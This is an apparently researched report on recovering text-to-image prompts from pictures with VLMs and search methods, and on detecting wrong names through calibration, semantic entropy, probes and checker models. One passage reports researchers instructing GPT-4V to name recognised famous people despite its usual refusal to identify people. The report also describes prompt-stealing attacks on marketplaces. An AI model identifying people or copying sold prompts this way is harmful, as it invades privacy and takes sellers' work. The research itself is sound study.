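VLMs can often write a prompt that produces a similar picture, but they rarely recover the original words. In a 2026 comparison, asking an open VLM for 60 prompts and keeping the best one matched or beat most earlier specialised methods. Revising the prompts step by step raised the similarity scores further, though people preferred the revised version in only 54.5% of comparisons. The main results in these studies don't measure how often the names in a prompt are right, and a prompt with a wrong name can still produce a convincing picture.

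### Why the original wording is often lost

Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, define the best prompt for a target image as the one whose pictures are most similar to it on average:

p* = the prompt p that maximises the average of s(I, Î)

Here, I is the target image, Î is an image that the text-to-image model generates from p, and s is a similarity score. The formula uses an average because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. The original prompt isn't part of the formula.

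Many prompts can fit the same picture. *Automated Black-box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (He, Robey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a broken robot overgrown with plants, whose prompt ended with modifiers such as "HD" and "hyper realistic" that an ordinary caption wouldn't include. A model could add such terms by imitating how people write prompts, but the image wouldn't show whether the user typed "HD", "4k" or neither.

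Modifiers make up much of what people type. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 3 million prompts and found that they focus largely on surface aesthetics. Some of these words have little effect. In *Visually Guided Decoding*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) shortened prompts from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. One prompt for a cat with an energy drink included "trending on artstation", "epic composition" and "8 k uhd". Shortened to "Cat drinks energy drink concept art wlop digital painting", it still gave similar pictures. Across the collection, shortening didn't greatly reduce similarity as measured by CLIP. If removing a word barely changes the picture, you can't tell from the picture whether the prompt included it. But CLIP may have missed some differences, so this result probably overstates how many words are redundant.

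The result also depends on chance, because most text-to-image models start from random noise and remove it in steps. The prompt strongly influences only a narrow range of these steps, according to earlier work summarised in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024). Even the original prompt will therefore usually produce a different picture if the noise is different. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that recovers the starting noise as well as a prompt, which gives a closer copy than readable words alone.

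### From tags to readable prompts

*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes how CLIP Interrogator, a tool from 2022, combines a caption with a list of tags. A captioning model called BLIP first describes the image's content. CLIP then scores the image against prepared lists of artists, styles and other prompt terms, and the tool adds the highest-scoring terms to the caption. The tool is still in use, and the same study used it to write prompts for 10,000 human-made artworks.

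The highest-scoring artist may have nothing to do with the picture. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) shows that the tool's prompt for an ordinary photograph of a bedroom includes "by Gregory Gillespie", the name of a painter. The name may be harmless or even useful as a modifier, but it would almost certainly be false as a credit in a photo archive.

Other methods search for the words that give the best score. PEZ, from 2023, adjusts a series of vectors to increase the CLIP similarity between text and picture, and converts each vector to the nearest token. For a picture of wolves in snow, its prompt began "choral timmsiemens jody liars riggs rodgers". Kim and colleagues explain such results with Bayes' rule:

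P(image | text) = P(image) × P(text | image) / P(text)

For a given picture, P(image) is fixed. A search for the text that makes the picture most probable therefore favours a low P(text), which means text that people are unlikely to write. Their own method, VGD, counteracts this by including the probability that a language model assigns to the text:

score = P_CLIP(image | text) × P_LLM(text)^α

The exponent α sets the weight given to fluent wording. On Lexica, images generated from VGD's prompts had an average CLIP similarity to the target of 0.735. Without the language model, similarity rose to 0.768, but the prompts were harder to read and less like the originals.

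*EDITOR* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a caption instead. The method converts the caption into vectors, adjusts them until the generated picture is close to the target, and uses another model to turn them back into text. It needs access to the text-to-image model's internals, so it can't work directly on a closed service such as Midjourney. The last step loses some information. The vectors for the final text had an average similarity of 0.74 to the ones the method had found, compared with only 0.17 when each vector was converted to the nearest word, as PEZ does.

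Li and colleagues compared EDITOR with earlier methods, including He and colleagues' PRISM, in which a VLM writes a prompt, compares the resulting picture with the target and tries again. The table shows results for 100 pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts and the images they produced.

| Method | CLIP similarity | LPIPS difference | Match with original prompt | Perplexity |
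|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.766 | 0.466 | 0.803 | 10,897 |
| VGD | 0.780 | 0.454 | 0.810 | 553 |
| PRISM | 0.822 | 0.403 | 0.808 | 191 |
| EDITOR | 0.807 | 0.385 | 0.823 | 105 |

LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look, and perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model. Lower is better for both. PRISM has the best CLIP score and EDITOR the best LPIPS score, so which method made the closer pictures depends on the measure.

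The column for the match with the original prompt uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Small differences in this score mean little. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on Lexica, VGD scored 0.801, and a version that ignored the picture still scored 0.791.

Williams and colleagues compared seven methods using 100 prompts and ten pictures from each. The search methods raised the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture, but plain captions from BLIP-2, BLIP's successor, often produced pictures closer to those from the original prompt. PRISM's prompts produced the closest pictures, though three of the four researchers had also helped to develop PRISM. Measuring the CLIP similarity between a prompt and a picture was evidently a poor substitute for generating pictures from the prompt and comparing them.

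### GPT-4V with lists of suggestions

In *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images*, Naseh, Thai and colleagues (2024) built an early system around GPT-4V to test whether someone could cheaply copy pictures from prompt marketplaces and stock agencies. They expected GPT-4V to miss some important keywords and names, so they gave it suggestions from two other models.

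The first suggestions were names and keywords. The team collected about 19 million Midjourney images with their prompts and fine-tuned a CLIP model on 2 million of these pairs. The fine-tuned model ranked the right prompt first for 92% of 10,000 test images, up from 80% before. For a new picture, the system looked up the most similar prompts and images in a set of 5 million and took names and keywords from them.

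A classifier suggested the 20 most likely modifiers from about 1,800 common terms, such as "octane render", "photorealistic" and "cinematic lighting". GPT-4V received the target picture, all the suggestions and a sample prompt. It selected what seemed to fit and wrote a prompt of 15 to 50 tokens. Midjourney or DALL-E 3 generated a picture from the prompt, and GPT-4V compared it with the target and revised the prompt. Similarity peaked after an average of 2.7 rounds, at a total cost of 23 to 27 cents.

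The table gives the results for single target pictures. The similarity scores compare CLIP vectors of the two pictures. Five people rated five pictures per row from 1 (completely different) to 5 (very similar), so each average comes from 25 ratings.

| Target picture | Pictures scored | Similarity: BLIP-2 | Similarity: CLIP Interrogator | Similarity: GPT-4V system | Rating: BLIP-2 | Rating: CLIP Interrogator | Rating: GPT-4V system |
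|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 50 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 3.60 | 4.04 | 4.52 |
| DALL-E 3 | 50 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.80 | 2.84 | 4.08 |
| Midjourney, copied with DALL-E 3 | 30 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 3.04 | 3.28 | 4.08 |
| Stock photograph | 30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 3.92 | 4.36 |

The GPT-4V system came first in every row, and in three further settings where it received several pictures made from one prompt. Its advantage was largest for DALL-E 3 pictures. But each row has only five rated pictures, so one unusual picture could noticeably change an average. The ratings don't follow the similarity scores closely either. Stock photographs had the system's lowest similarity score but a higher rating than DALL-E 3 pictures.

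The results tables have no row for GPT-4V on its own, so the gain over the older tools could come from the suggestions, the revisions or GPT-4V's better descriptions. Naseh and colleagues may be right that GPT-4V misses names and keywords, but they didn't measure how often it does or how much the lists help.

### Wrong and missing names in the failures

Naseh and colleagues' appendix shows three of the system's worst results. In the first, the original prompt asked for water pouring over the head of the actress Awkwafina. Her name was on the list of suggestions, but GPT-4V's prompt named another actress, Constance Wu. Naseh and colleagues say GPT-4V failed to select the right name, but that doesn't explain why it wrote a wrong one. They don't report whether Wu's name was also on the list, so it may have come from the suggestions.

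The case also shows how instructions can affect refusals. GPT-4V normally refused to identify people, but Naseh and colleagues told it to directly name any famous person it recognised who was on the list, rather than write that a character resembled someone. It named a person in at least this case.

In the second failure, the original prompt named four men, including Alex Silva and Jesse Chevan, but Midjourney generated people who didn't look like them. GPT-4V's prompt described a 1970s portrait of "nerdy young men with curly hair" and round glasses. Naseh and colleagues count the missing names partly as a failure of their system, but nobody could have recovered those names from an image of other people.

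The user's third prompt was only "adult kids with black hairs talking real image", so Midjourney determined almost everything else in the picture. The system wrote a much more specific prompt that included punk fashion and tattoos. These details may have matched the picture, but they weren't in the user's prompt.

### Asking for many prompts and revising them

PromptEvolver, the method by Buchnick and colleagues, improves prompts by a procedure modelled on evolution. It uses Qwen3-VL and the text-to-image model FLUX.2-klein-4B:

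1. The VLM looks at the target picture and writes ten different prompts of about 50 words.
2. The text-to-image model generates three pictures from each prompt, and the prompt's score is their average similarity to the target.
3. The method picks two prompts, favouring high scores. The VLM compares them with the target, keeps what they agree on and chooses the more accurate version where they differ.
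4. In 10% of cases, the VLM also makes one to three further corrections.
5. After ten new prompts, the method keeps the best ten of the old and new ones together.

Steps 2 to 5 run for five generations, so the method tries 60 prompts. For comparison, the researchers asked the same VLM for 60 prompts at once and kept the one with the highest-scoring pictures. This simple baseline also generates 180 pictures to choose the best prompt, so it isn't equivalent to a user asking for one prompt.

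The table shows average similarity for 100 pictures from each of three collections. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. DreamSim is a similarity measure that combines several image encoders, including CLIP, and its developers adjusted it to agree with human judgements. The last two rows show PromptEvolver when it used CLIP or DreamSim to choose between prompts.

| Method | Lexica: CLIP | Lexica: DreamSim | COCO: CLIP | COCO: DreamSim | CelebA: CLIP | CelebA: DreamSim |
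|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| VGD | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Best of 60 VLM prompts | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| PromptEvolver, using CLIP | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| PromptEvolver, using DreamSim | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

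The 60-prompt baseline had better DreamSim scores than every older method on all five collections in the study, but its CLIP scores were behind CLIP Interrogator's on three of them. The comparison isn't quite even, because the older methods' developers designed them for other text-to-image models. But when Buchnick and colleagues ran the baseline with an older generator, SDXL-Turbo, its DreamSim scores were still higher than the older methods' on every collection. A better VLM therefore seems to help more than a cleverer search with a weaker one.

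Revising the prompt raised whichever score the method was using. But when it used CLIP, its DreamSim scores fell slightly below the baseline's. Some of the changes therefore improved the CLIP score without making the images more similar as measured by DreamSim.

PromptEvolver's advantage was smaller when people judged the pictures. Buchnick and colleagues had 94 volunteers compare the two methods' pictures with the target, using a mix of PromptEvolver's versions. Of 956 comparisons, 521 (54.5%) favoured PromptEvolver, whereas the version that used CLIP had beaten the baseline's CLIP score for 455 of 500 pictures (91%). The preference was strongest for Lexica's AI-generated pictures, at 62.9%. For CelebA, PromptEvolver won only 43.8% of 192 comparisons. That result could be due to chance, but it does not support the higher scores for portraits in the table.

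Buchnick and colleagues also gave the finished prompts to other text-to-image models. On COCO, revision had raised the CLIP score from 0.79 to 0.83 with the original generator. With SD3.5-Turbo, the baseline and revised prompts both scored 0.77, and with SDXL-Turbo, revision raised the score by only 0.01. On Lexica, about 0.02 of the original 0.05 gain remained with the other models. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from wording that suits the original generator.

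Revision can correct a detail only if the VLM detects it at some point. One photograph showed a man in a tuxedo with his bow tie undone. None of the prompts mentioned this, and the final picture showed the tie tied. In other cases the extra rounds added useful details. For a picture of a lorry, the first prompt included the company name "Midlothian Skip Hire", and the final one also included the number plate. Both were written on the lorry, so the VLM could read them without recognising anything.

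### Checking each claim against part of the picture

PROVE, the method by Mallick and colleagues, is meant to make the prompt accurate before it is used to generate an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first writes a caption and lists the visible objects. A detector then draws a box around each object it can find, and the VLM describes each box separately, at full resolution. A program splits these descriptions into short claims, such as "red umbrella" or "wet fur".

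CLIP scores each claim against its own part of the picture. PROVE keeps the claim if it fits almost as well as the plain label for the object:

similarity(region, claim) ≥ similarity(region, label) − 0.03

Suppose the umbrella in the Seattle photograph scores 0.25 for the label "umbrella". "Red umbrella" would pass if it scored at least 0.22. If "blue umbrella" scored 0.20, PROVE would keep only "umbrella". Mallick and colleagues allow this margin because CLIP scores tend to fall as a text becomes longer and more specific, even when the text is accurate. The margin can also let through a wrong detail that scores only slightly lower than the label.

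The first caption goes into the prompt unchecked, so if it placed the woman in front of "Taipei 101", the wrong name would remain. Counts and positions aren't checked either. PROVE calculates them directly from the boxes because CLIP is poor at both. The prompt for the bedroom photograph mentions "a ceiling fan" and later "two fans", perhaps because the detector found the same fan twice.

Mallick and colleagues tested 100 pictures from each of three collections. For Lexica, they generated the target pictures from the original prompts. The table shows results with the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev. DINO scores compare the pictures using an image encoder trained without text. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) describes the closest competitor, which finds the subject by reinforcement learning and then searches for modifiers.

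| Method | COCO: DINO | COCO: LPIPS | COCO: CLIP | Lexica: DINO | Lexica: LPIPS | Lexica: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.426 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.755 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.520 | 0.679 | 0.716 | 0.607 | 0.599 | 0.790 |
| VGD | 0.357 | 0.690 | 0.674 | 0.468 | 0.627 | 0.761 |
| VLM asked directly | 0.578 | 0.660 | 0.754 | 0.621 | 0.598 | 0.770 |
| PromptMiner | 0.518 | 0.755 | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.560 | 0.890 |
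| PROVE | 0.660 | 0.647 | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.560 | 0.853 |

PROVE did best on COCO's photographs. On Lexica, it matched PromptMiner on DINO and LPIPS but did worse on CLIP. With a different generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, simply asking the VLM gave slightly better DINO and LPIPS scores on Lexica than PROVE. PROVE's lead is therefore clearest for photographs of everyday scenes with several objects, which it was designed for.

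The table also supports Buchnick and colleagues' finding about simple requests. On COCO, the VLM beat BLIP, CLIP Interrogator and VGD on all three measures when asked directly, without choosing from 60 attempts.

These results don't show how much the claim check contributes to PROVE's lead, because longer prompts alone could explain much of it. In the published examples, PROVE's prompts were a paragraph long, while the VLM that was asked directly wrote a single sentence. The main comparison includes neither a version of PROVE without the check nor VLM-written prompts of similar length.

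Mallick and colleagues also compared the recovered prompts with Lexica's originals. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, PROVE's prompts scored 0.470 and those from the VLM that was asked directly scored 0.466, even though PROVE's pictures were much closer to the target.

### What the similarity scores miss

Each measure responds to some differences between pictures more than others.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss or misjudge |
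|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Overall content, with one vector per picture | Counts, positions and fine detail |
| DINO | Visual features learned without text | Differences that matter for meaning but hardly change the features, such as one letter on a sign |
| LPIPS | Visual features at matching places in the two pictures | A good match in which the same objects have moved |
| DreamSim | A combination of encoders, adjusted to human judgements | Details that all of its encoders represent poorly |
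| Human rating | Whatever the rater notices | Details outside the rater's attention or knowledge |

None of these measures can reliably detect a wrong name, because they compare pictures and don't check the prompt against the facts. If a prompt names Taipei 101 instead of the Space Needle, the generated picture may show the wrong tower and score lower. The score would also fall if an umbrella moved or a dog changed colour, so a lower score doesn't show that a name is wrong. A wrong name can also leave the picture almost unchanged, as an irrelevant artist's name might. A correct name can lower the score if the text-to-image model doesn't know it and draws someone else.

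Comparing the prompt with the original text can also miss a wrong name, because one error in a fifty-word prompt has little effect on a score for overall meaning. A photograph has no original prompt, and its human caption may not include the name. Someone therefore has to check names separately.

A score can also be low because of the text-to-image model. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, a 2025 study, notes that AI-generated pictures may not show what their prompts described. One way to account for this is to run the original prompt again with new noise and score the result. If the original prompt scored only 0.85, a recovered prompt that scored 0.84 would be nearly as good as possible. The tables above don't include this score for the original prompts.

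Scores can also be too high if the method and the test rely on related models. Kim and colleagues used one CLIP model to write prompts and a larger one to evaluate them. On Lexica, VGD scored 0.735 with a CLIP model trained on LAION's web images and 0.626 to 0.655 with two of OpenAI's. They attribute the difference to Stable Diffusion's use of the LAION-trained model. But their evaluation model comes from the same family, so shared biases could explain part of the difference.

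Mallick and colleagues raise the same objection to PromptMiner, that it uses one generator for both the targets and the copies, and the same score for training and evaluation. They tested the effect of sharing a generator by making Lexica's target pictures with one and the copies with another. PROVE led on DINO by 0.645 to 0.593, and by 0.641 to 0.615 when the generators were swapped. PromptMiner kept a small lead on CLIP in one of the two tests. The two methods had tied on DINO when the generator was shared, which suggests that some of PromptMiner's earlier success depended on using the same generator.

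Scores from different papers also aren't comparable. For PEZ's prompts on COCO, Kim and colleagues report CLIP scores of 0.670 to 0.687, Li and colleagues 0.745, and Buchnick and colleagues 0.73, but the papers used different pictures, text-to-image models and versions of CLIP.

### Sold prompts and artists' work

Prompt inversion can also be used to steal prompts that are for sale. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023) explains that customers on prompt marketplaces look at sample pictures before they buy a prompt. A VLM needs only those pictures to try to reconstruct it. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a portrait prompt on sale for $15, and warns that an attacker could resell a stolen prompt on another marketplace. Naseh and colleagues estimated that an attempt already cost only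 23 to 27 cents per picture in 2024.

Defences have had limited success. Mallick and colleagues tried four ways of altering pictures before PROVE analysed them. The most effective, a semi-transparent text watermark, reduced the DINO score on Lexica only from 0.741 to 0.657, and it spoils the sample for buyers.

Photographers and painters worry about copies of their work, whether or not a prompt was ever for sale. Mallick and colleagues designed PROVE to leave out artists' names, which avoids false credits like the one for the bedroom photograph. But a detailed description of colours, lighting and composition can still let someone reproduce much of an artist's style.

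## Can a wrong description or name be detected?

A wrong description or name can sometimes be detected, but rarely from a single answer. When asked, models tend to report high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Asking the same question several times works better, as does having a second model compare the description with the picture, but both methods miss many errors. Signals inside a model can also help, though some of the best-scoring ones depend on little more than how late a word appears in the caption.

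### How far off is stated confidence?

A model is well calibrated if the confidence it states matches how often it is right. Of the names it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

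ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model names 20 buildings and states its confidence each time.

| Average confidence in bin | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 25 points |
| 95% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 35 points |

The ECE is 4/20 × 5 + 6/20 × 25 + 10/20 × 35 = 26 points. Because this model is overconfident in every bin, that equals its average confidence (81%) minus its accuracy (55%).

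For WorldVQA, the naming test on which the best models got about half the answers right, Zhou and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Every model was badly overconfident. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy), at 37.9%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level and as accurate as in the main test, its stated confidence averaged about 84%, while 46% of its answers were right.

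Gemini 3 Pro gave at least 95% confidence in over 85% of cases, but it got only 47.4% right in the main test. Even if all its right answers were among those high-confidence cases, at most about 56% of them (47.4/85) could have been right. GPT-5.1 was the only model that made real use of low confidence scores, although its expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly worse than Kimi K2.5's. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models are overconfident because training data contains too few examples of uncertainty and later training rewards assertive answers, but they tested neither explanation.

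Newer models are not clearly better calibrated. *MSQA* (2026), a text-only test of cultural knowledge, reports an ECE of 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models in that test were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. Rewording the request doesn't solve the problem either. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compares six ways of asking four multimodal models for their confidence, and the models often stated 95% or more confidence in wrong answers.

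### A low calibration error can still be useless

A model that is right 55% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 55% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. ECE can also make a model look better just because the questions are easier.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example, with confidence measured from the probabilities of the words in the answer instead of a stated score. On one set of 2,000 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average confidence of 99.9% and an accuracy of 55.6%, for an ECE of 0.443. On another 2,000, all its answers were again in the top confidence bin, but 91.1% were right, so the ECE fell to 0.087. The confidence was equally uninformative in both cases. Similarly, *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between models' ECE and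 their accuracy, so in that test the ECE added little information beyond accuracy.

Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a warning separates wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

How well a model's stated confidence separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones depends partly on the task. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated every answer at or below a cut-off as a refusal. As they raised the cut-off, the choice of which questions to refuse got steadily better for questions about documents but steadily worse for more visual questions, where the ratings were bunched together and differed little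 between answerable and unanswerable questions.

### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence falls, as one would expect, when it writes "wait" or "let me recheck" while reasoning towards an answer. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it that other researchers had trained to state better-calibrated confidence (*VL-Calibration*, 2026).

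They cut off the reasoning just before each expression of doubt, and again after the sentence containing it, and measured the model's confidence in the same answer at both points. Confidence moved by two percentage points or less in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for the specially trained version. Neither model's confidence fell consistently.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that rechecks a step may find that the step was right. In a second experiment, which avoids that problem, the researchers hid part or all of the reasoning from the model when it stated its confidence. Confidence dropped a little as they hid up to 75% of the text, then rose again when they hid everything. If the model had based its confidence on the reasoning, it should have been least confident when it saw none, although completely hidden text is also an unusual input.

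The training reduced the calibration error without fixing this problem. A larger version of the trained model had an ECE of only 0.081, yet was slightly more confident without its reasoning than with it. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking each answer. Much of their evidence comes from mathematical problems with diagrams, and the models are small, so the effect could be weaker when a large model names a building.

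### Asking the same question again

If a model calls a tower the Space Needle in one conversation and Taipei 101 in the next, at least one answer is wrong. Semantic entropy turns such disagreement into a score. The tester samples several answers, groups the ones that mean the same thing and calculates

H = −Σ p(group) × log₂ p(group)

Ten answers that all say "Space Needle" give an entropy of 0. Seven for "Space Needle" and three for "Taipei 101" give 0.88.

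This method can miss a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that called a bag in a picture a "pouch" every time. When they added slight noise to the picture, the answers split between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

To use this effect, the method makes ten slightly noisy copies of the picture, asks the same question about each, groups the answers by meaning and measures how far apart the groups are. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers. A-OKVQA has everyday photographs with questions that need outside knowledge, and VILP has pictures chosen to contradict the answer a model would predict from the question.

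| Warning | A-OKVQA: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | A-OKVQA: Gemma-3-4B | A-OKVQA: Qwen3-VL-8B | VILP: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VILP: Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 63.5 | 65.4 | 70.0 | 52.1 | 50.3 |
| Uncertainty of each word | 62.5 | 53.0 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 52.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 70.2 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Noisy copies | 78.3 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 66.5 |

In every column, comparing repeated answers detects errors better than using the model's stated confidence. Most of the further gain on A-OKVQA comes from adding noise, not from the new way of scoring the groups. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, noise raised the score of ordinary semantic entropy from 70.2 to 76.1. But on VILP, where the model's learned associations are misleading, even the best score is only about 65, so many wrong answers still can't be told apart from right ones.

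Rewording the question also produces more varied answers, but Ta and colleagues found that the differences mostly depended on the wording. When they combined reworded questions with noisy pictures, answers to the same wording tended to fall into the same group whatever the noise. Disagreement between rewordings may therefore reflect the model's sensitivity to the prompt rather than difficulty in interpreting the picture.

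The best warning of a wrong answer can also change when a model reasons first. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares three measures of confidence: the probability of the answer's words, the model's own rating, and the share of repeated answers that agree. Word probability had the lowest calibration error in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 with reasoning. One likely explanation is that once a model has written a name in its reasoning, it is almost certain to repeat it in the answer, so the name's probability is no longer a good indication of whether it is correct.

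One of those tests asks for the breed of a cat or dog, a task similar to telling a Bichon Frise from a poodle. With reasoning, Gemma-3-4B had a calibration error of 0.161 for agreement and 0.287 for its own rating. Agreement was clearly the better guide, but it was still off by 16 percentage points on average.

### Can a model's internal vectors show that it will get a name wrong?

Researchers with access to a model's internal vectors can train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. *HALP* (2026) reports that probes on eight models could predict the risk of hallucination before the models generated any text. The most useful vectors differed from model to model.

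The most direct evidence on names comes from Vo and colleagues, who used a tree of tests to sort errors into failures of recognition and failures of recall. They trained a probe to predict whether the model would pass their yes-or-no recognition test, using the vector at the last image token from four of the model's later layers.

The probe's result is measured by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. The probe ranks all examples by how likely the model is to recognise the entity, and PR-AUC is roughly the average precision of that ranking over all levels of recall. In a random ranking, precision at every cut-off is about equal to the share of examples that the model recognises. That share was about three-quarters here, so a random ranking would score about 75.

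| Model | Probe on image token | Best answer-based uncertainty measure | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8 | 81.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.3 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.4 | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 86.1 | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| Average | 86.7 | 77.7 | 74.5 |

On average, the probe covers almost half of the distance between chance and a perfect score, and the best answer-based measure covers about an eighth. Semantic entropy, one of the answer-based measures, averaged 77.3. Its weak result is partly due to the task, because the models were answering factual questions, and answers can vary for reasons other than failing to recognise the entity.

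Despite its average score, the image-token probe did no better than chance for Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the four models. A different probe, based on the last few tokens of the prompt and the attention between them, reached 87.1 for that model. Anyone using a probe would have to find out which vectors work for their own model.

Some of the recognition probe's success may also come from detecting blur rather than unfamiliar things. The unrecognised examples in the tree include the deliberately degraded photographs, and the same image-token vectors were extremely good at telling degraded pictures from unknown entities (97.0, against 31.4 for chance).

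The probes also lost accuracy on new kinds of subjects. The recognition probe, trained on PopVQA's celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, scored 74.7 on iNaturalist's plants and animals. That is about the average chance level in the table, though Vo and colleagues don't give the chance level for this test.

Other probes predicted whether a model that had recognised the entity would also answer the factual question correctly. The best scored 62.7, against 29.6 for chance, a similar improvement to the one for recognition. It was much harder to tell whether a model lacked a fact or had it but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. The best score for this was 53.5, against 49.8 for chance.

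### Signals that depend on word position

Other internal signals need no training and give each word in a caption its own warning score. Chen and colleagues tested whether seven of these signals stay reliable when conditions change. They used captions from six open models and identified invented objects with CHAIR.

The baseline rated an object as more suspicious the later it appeared in the caption, without using the picture or the meaning of the words. The table shows AUROC for the baseline and five of the signals.

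| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of the word | 72.2 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| Word missing from image patches (Logit Lens) | 74.8 | 69.1 | 76.2 |
| Low similarity between the word and the image | 82.8 | 64.7 | 79.5 |
| Low or unusual attention to the image | 81.4 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Attention to earlier words of the caption | 83.4 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
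| Position in the caption only | 83.2 | 73.9 | 79.7 |

The best internal signal beat word position by less than one point for the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, and by four to eight points for the three newer models. But the best signal was not the same for all three newer models, and the similarity signal that worked best for Gemma 4 did worse than word position for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Three further experiments, reported mainly for LLaVA-1.5-13B, show why some of these signals are fragile. In the first, Chen and colleagues either deleted the sentences before an object, which moved the object closer to the start, or replaced them with irrelevant text, and compared the results. Position alone accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall in the two attention-based scores.

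The second test replaced the photograph with a grey image and kept the caption, which should make any signal that uses the picture useless. Word probability and the Logit Lens signal fell to chance or below, but the two attention-based signals worked almost as well as before, so they were evidently detecting invented objects with little help from the image.

The third experiment used the prompt that asks for the smallest and least obvious things first, so that invented objects appear earlier. The accuracy of both attention-based signals fell nearly to chance. This matters because a blind user may well ask about small details first, and because many questions about names have answers too short for position to help detect errors.

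Some of the weaker signals improve detection when combined with position. A classifier that combined all seven signals with position reached an AUROC of 89 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, six points higher than position alone. Word probability was one of the weakest signals by itself but improved the combination, probably because it catches errors that depend on the image.

### A second model as a checker

An outside checker can look for errors using only the image and the text. *HalDec-Bench*, the benchmark of model-written captions, tests how well VLMs do this. It contains about 104,000 sentences that people marked as correct or incorrect, excluding those that could not be judged from the image. The VLM receives the image and one sentence and rates how well they match on a scale from 0 to 100.

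The table shows AUROC for seven of the checkers. The columns show whose captions they checked, and the average covers eight caption writers. ShareGPT4V is an older open model for writing captions.

| Checker | ShareGPT4V's captions | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini 3 Pro's | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
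| GPT-5-mini | 81.5 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 55.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.9 | 65.5 | 57.6 | 54.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| TripletCLIP | 50.7 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to account for how words combine, was hardly better than guessing. Large VLMs did much better, but mainly on captions written by weaker models. Better models make fewer and subtler mistakes, and no checker scored above 63 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions.

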